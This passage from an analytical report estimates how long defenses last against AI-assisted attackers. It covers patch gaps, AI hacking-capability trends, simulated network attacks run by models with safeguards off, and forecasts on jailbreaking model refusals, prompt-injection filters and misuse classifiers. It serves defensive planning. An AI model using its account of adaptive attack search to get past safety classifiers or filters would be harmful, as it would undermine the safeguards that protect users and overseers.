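The last condition is how quickly the defender can repair the defense after a bypass. A filter that attackers bypass in a day may still be useful if the defender can replace it in an hour.

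### When a defense holds

These conditions fit into a simple comparison. Let N be the average number of tries needed for a bypass, r the number of tries the attacker can make per hour, and D the number of hours the defender needs to notice a bypass and change the defense. The defense holds, roughly, while

N / r > D.

N depends on feedback, the variety of attacks and the false-alarm rate. Suppose each bypass works until the defender changes the defense, and the attacker then has to start again. The defense is open for a fraction D / (D + N/r) of the time, where D is the repair time and N/r is the search time. If the two are equal, it is open half the time. For it to be closed 95% of the time, the search has to take 19 times as long as the repair.

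RAT's search took two minutes, and the two weeks that Cruz allowed for a patch is about 10,000 times as long, so this case fails the test badly. The test is easier to meet for classifiers on a company's own servers. If Anthropic needed a week to notice the Boundary Point attack and retrain, its classifiers would hold as long as the attacker made fewer than about 3,900 queries an hour across all accounts. Keeping them unbroken 95% of the time would require a limit of about 200 queries an hour.

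The model is too favorable to the defender in one respect, because a repair may not force the attacker to start over. After a new signature blocks one payload, RAT still has information about which group of payloads to try next, so its second search could be much shorter. Defenders may also take longer to notice the bypass than to fix it, since a filter raises no alarm about an attack it has let through.

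If a structural control has no flaws, N is infinite and the attacker's speed makes no difference. If it has an undiscovered flaw, N is finite but unknown. The V8 sandbox had such flaws, and a more skilled model found ways out that weaker ones missed.

### Why faster exploits now change little

With patches, the attacker's search starts when the fix becomes public. Xiao and colleagues measured a median of 19 days, or 456 hours, between the publication of a Firefox fix and the release containing it. Mythos Preview needed an hour for its first exploit. The table shows how many hours an exploit would exist before users could install the fix.

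| Gap before the release | Exploit takes 14 days | Exploit takes 12 hours | Exploit takes 1 hour | Exploit takes 1 minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 days | 120 | 444 | 455 | 456 |
| 7 days | 0 | 156 | 167 | 168 |
| 1 day | 0 | 12 | 23 | 24 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cutting the attacker's time from 14 days to one hour nearly quadruples the exposure in the first row, but cutting it further to one minute adds only an hour. Attackers have already gained almost all they can from speed, and a defender can now reduce the exposure substantially only by shortening the gap. Even with weekly releases, the average wait of three or four days is more than 70 times the hour an attacker needs.

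Greater skill would still help attackers. Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 18 flaws, and an attacker who could exploit all of them would have more than twice as many ways in. Each attempt was limited to three million tokens, so a higher limit might also have produced more exploits.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, came to a similar conclusion before any of these models existed. They estimated the share of machines that could be exploited by multiplying the share still unpatched by the share of flaws that have an exploit. In the data they used, about 13% of flaws had an exploit after one day and 43% after 30 days, while a typical patch took about 100 days to reach half of the machines. The exploitable share peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. These results apply to flaws disclosed before a patch was ready, which made up 22%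 of the total.

They then removed each delay in turn. Writing patches instantly barely helped, because most of the delay comes from installing them, but writing exploits instantly made things much worse. If exploits and patches are both written instantly, then with their installation curve, 68% of machines are still exploitable after 55 days. Installing patches five times faster would cut that to 15%. AI tools that write patches are therefore likely to help much less than changes that let administrators install patches sooner.

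### How fast attackers are improving

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially beat that trend, and AISI hasn't determined whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster one.

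The nonprofit METR makes similar estimates, mainly from software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models could then complete tasks of up to 27 hours in about half of attempts, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over two years, task length would grow 8-fold if it doubled every 8 months, 34-fold at 4.7 months and about 100-fold at 3.6 months.

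The doubling times are more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AISI's pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model.

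AISI's test also has few hard tasks left. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but this limit understates what the models can do with more tokens. In July, the institute warned that lower-budget tests may lead companies and governments to underestimate cyber risks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

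AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. In the spring, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulation in three of ten. Neither network had active defenses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In results published on December 1, both Astra models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

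AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap may be wider for exploits. In July, AISI and its US counterpart CAISI tested a Chinese model then slated for open release and found it well below the frontier (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

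### Why task length is not time to bypass

A model that can complete tasks 100 times longer won't necessarily break a defense 100 times faster. METR's figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it understates the danger when an attacker needs only one success and a program can check the results. For example, if a model solves a very long task in 1 of 100 attempts on average, an attacker who runs 100 attempts in parallel has a 63% chance of at least one success. The OpenBSD search worked this way, with 1,000 runs and an automatic check for crashes.

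Human working time may be the wrong measure for a filter. Scrambling the letters in a request takes no expertise, and success against GPT-4o depended mainly on the number of tries. A more capable model doesn't scramble letters any better, but it can choose its tries more cleverly, as Gemini 4 Argon did when it beat defended agents that a weaker model couldn't. Nobody has measured how much each doubling of task length reduces the number of tries needed.

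Even for software tasks, the time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AISI's tasks behave the same way, some of the early growth in its figures required little improvement in the models.

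Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. He found that, at 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times those OpenAI and Google had measured internally. METR's update found that models remain weaker at judgment. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

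This objection applies less to finding flaws and writing exploits, where a program can check the result. Choosing a target, staying unnoticed and deciding what to steal are closer to the messy work Naam describes. So the measured trends are a better guide to how quickly exploits will improve than to how quickly complete attacks will. AISI cautions that its task lengths don't measure how well models would do against defended, real-world systems.

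### Will the bugs run out?

Better searchers help defenders too, but how much depends on how many flaws are left. Lohn and Jackson model the number of new flaws found per week as

R(t) = C·t^(−α),

where t is the number of weeks since the search began, C is the initial rate and α determines how quickly discoveries slow down. Adding up the discoveries from the end of week 1 to week T gives

S(T) = C/(1 − α) · [T^(1−α) − 1].

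The total levels off at C/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and grows without limit if α is below 1. Lohn and Jackson took α values from earlier studies, using 2 to 4 for a simple fuzzer that ignores coverage and about 0.4 for the people submitting flaws to reward programs, taken collectively. They compared both with two imagined AI searchers, one ten times faster than the people and one more creative, with an α ten times smaller. The totals below are calculated from the formula, treating "ten times faster" as doing ten weeks' work in one.

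| Searcher | C | α | Found in 1 year | Found in 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple fuzzer | 85.5 | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| People in a reward program | 6 | 0.4 | 97 | about 420 |
| Ten times faster than the people | 24 | 0.4 | about 390 | about 1,660 |
| More creative than the people | 6 | 0.04 | about 270 | about 2,520 |

The fast searcher is ahead for about three years, then the creative one overtakes it. Lohn and Jackson conclude that speed is better for clearing out flaws before a release. A more creative searcher could be counterproductive because it would keep finding new flaws for defenders to manage and attackers to use.

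Coverage-guided fuzzers are on the boundary between the two cases. Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of effort adds about the same number of bugs, so the total keeps growing, but only logarithmically. This corresponds to an α of 1.

The α values for people may not describe a single AI searcher. New people can join a reward program with new ideas, which keeps the crowd's α low even if each person runs out of flaws to report. A series of new AI models might behave like such a crowd. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that no software has infinitely many flaws, so their mathematical model must eventually fail.

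Mozilla thinks defenders can reach that point. It argues that Firefox is modular so that people can reason about whether each part is correct, which makes its flaws unlikely to take forms beyond human understanding. Attackers used to gain an advantage by putting months of expert work into finding one flaw that automated tools couldn't find. That advantage shrinks if machines can find everything an expert can. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes the claim that the defects are "finite" to Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley.

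A finite supply of flaws can last a long time, especially if developers keep adding to it. Suppose they add ten flaws a month, and defenders find and fix a fraction f of the remaining flaws each month. The number left settles at 10/f, which is 200 flaws if defenders fix 5% a month and 20 if they fix 50%. If defenders who fix 50% a month also catch nine of every ten new flaws before release, the number falls to two. The flaws never run out in this example, but an attacker has far fewer to find.

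The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. Mozilla's second AI search of Firefox found 12 times as many flaws as the first, while the latest scan of curl turned up only five, all of low severity. Mozilla also sees a risk that AI-written code will become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs will grow more complex at least as fast as the ability to find them improves.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did, by letting them fix flaws before new code ships. They think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

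Giving defenders a model first helps only if they can fix what it finds. If downloadable models are four to seven months behind, defenders have about that long before attackers can use a similar model without restrictions. Only about 12% of the flaws reported from Anthropic's open-source scans are known to be patched, so defenders are losing most of that head start.

### Forecasts

The forecasts below are this report's own judgments. The probabilities are rough and include the chance that nobody publishes the necessary test.

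| Defense | Forecast | Probability | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web firewalls | By the end of 2027, a published automated search gets working SQL injections past the Core Rule Set at level 2 in under 1,000 tries on average | 75% | No such result by then |
| Model refusals | By the end of 2027, a published attack with up to 10,000 tries per request gets harmful answers to over half of a standard test set from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or a newer flagship model from either company, with outside classifiers off | 45% | No such result by then |
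| Prompt injection filters | Through 2027, no filter that only reads text keeps an independent adaptive attack with 500 tries per goal below 10% success while costing the agent less than a tenth of its completed tasks | 75% | One published test in which a filter does both |
| Misuse classifiers | During 2027, an outside team reports a universal cyber jailbreak, found in under 40 hours of expert work, for a new flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | 80% | No such report by the end of the year |
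| Patching by organizations | Verizon's 2027 report gives a median of more than 21 days to completely fix flaws on CISA's list | 85% | A median of 21 days or less |
| The patch gap | By the end of 2027, a published test shows a downloadable model writing exploits within a day for at least a quarter of 15 or more recent browser or operating system patches | 75% | No such result by then |
| Finding and fixing bugs | In the second half of 2027, Firefox averages fewer than 100 security fixes a month | 65% | An average of 100 or more |
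| V8's sandbox | By the end of 2027, a model runs its own code on more than 30 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws | 80% | No such result by then |
| Memory-safe languages | Through 2028, Google's published figures for Android's Rust code stay below 10 memory-safety flaws per million lines | 90% | A published figure of 10 or more |
| Limits on agents | Through 2027, published adaptive attacks with at least 500 tries per goal succeed less than 5% of the time against CaMeL with its policies on | 75% | A published success rate of 5% or more |
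| Machine-checked proofs | Through 2028, nobody publishes an input that breaks a property proved for one of Anthropic's 123 libraries, under the conditions the proof assumes | 95% | One such input |

If these probabilities are about right, two or three of the 11 forecasts should fail. Forecasts about AI can also look wrong and later seem about right. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of 2026. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though it comes from a new set of tasks.

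The firewall forecast is fairly safe because one older generator already got about one payload in 350 past ModSecurity at level 2 without any feedback. However, some of those payloads may not have worked, and researchers may test other firewalls instead. The refusal forecast is the least certain. Repeatedly varying a request got past the 2024 models' refusals, but Fable 5 gave harmful answers in only 0.04% of attempts that used simple disguises, and nobody has published how it responds to thousands of variations of the same request.

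Prompt injection filters have to let ordinary office notes through, and successful attacks often look like those notes. A much better model might tell the two apart by understanding the user's task. The classifier forecast is about cyber misuse because AISI found several cyber jailbreaks within hours in 2026. Biological safeguards should hold longer, since they can be stricter. OpenAI's next model refused far more of the company's cyber jailbreak tests, so 40 hours may no longer be enough to find a jailbreak.

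In Verizon's latest data, organizations took longer to fix known flaws, and most of the reasons, such as testing and downtime, have little to do with how quickly anyone can write a patch. Pressure from governments could shorten the median time to fix, but probably won't halve it from one report to the next. For the patch gap, the end of 2027 is 20 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and downloadable models usually lag by much less than that. The main reasons for doubt are Kimi K3's weak exploit results and the chance that nobody runs the test.

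Firefox's monthly fixes should fall well below April's 423 as Mozilla works through the old flaws. They may not return to 2025's 20 to 30 a month, because better searchers will also find more of the flaws in new code. If the monthly average stays above 100, either there are more old flaws than Mozilla expects or developers are adding new ones faster.

The V8 forecast is high because Mythos Preview already used close to half of the 41 flaws to run its own code, and newer models are much better at writing exploits. The flaws and their patches are also public, so models may have seen solutions in training. A high score would therefore be weaker evidence about new V8 flaws than about these 41.

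A tenfold rise in known Rust flaws would still leave Google's figure well below 10 per million lines. Better searchers will probably find more mistakes in unsafe code, but that code is a small part of the total. CaMeL is more likely to miss its target, because an attacker with hundreds of tries can look for permitted actions that do harm, and someone has to write a correct policy for every tool. The proofs leave attackers much less room, because defeating one would take an error in the proof checker or in the translation from code to proof. Attackers are more likely to succeed by using the library in a way the proof doesn't cover.
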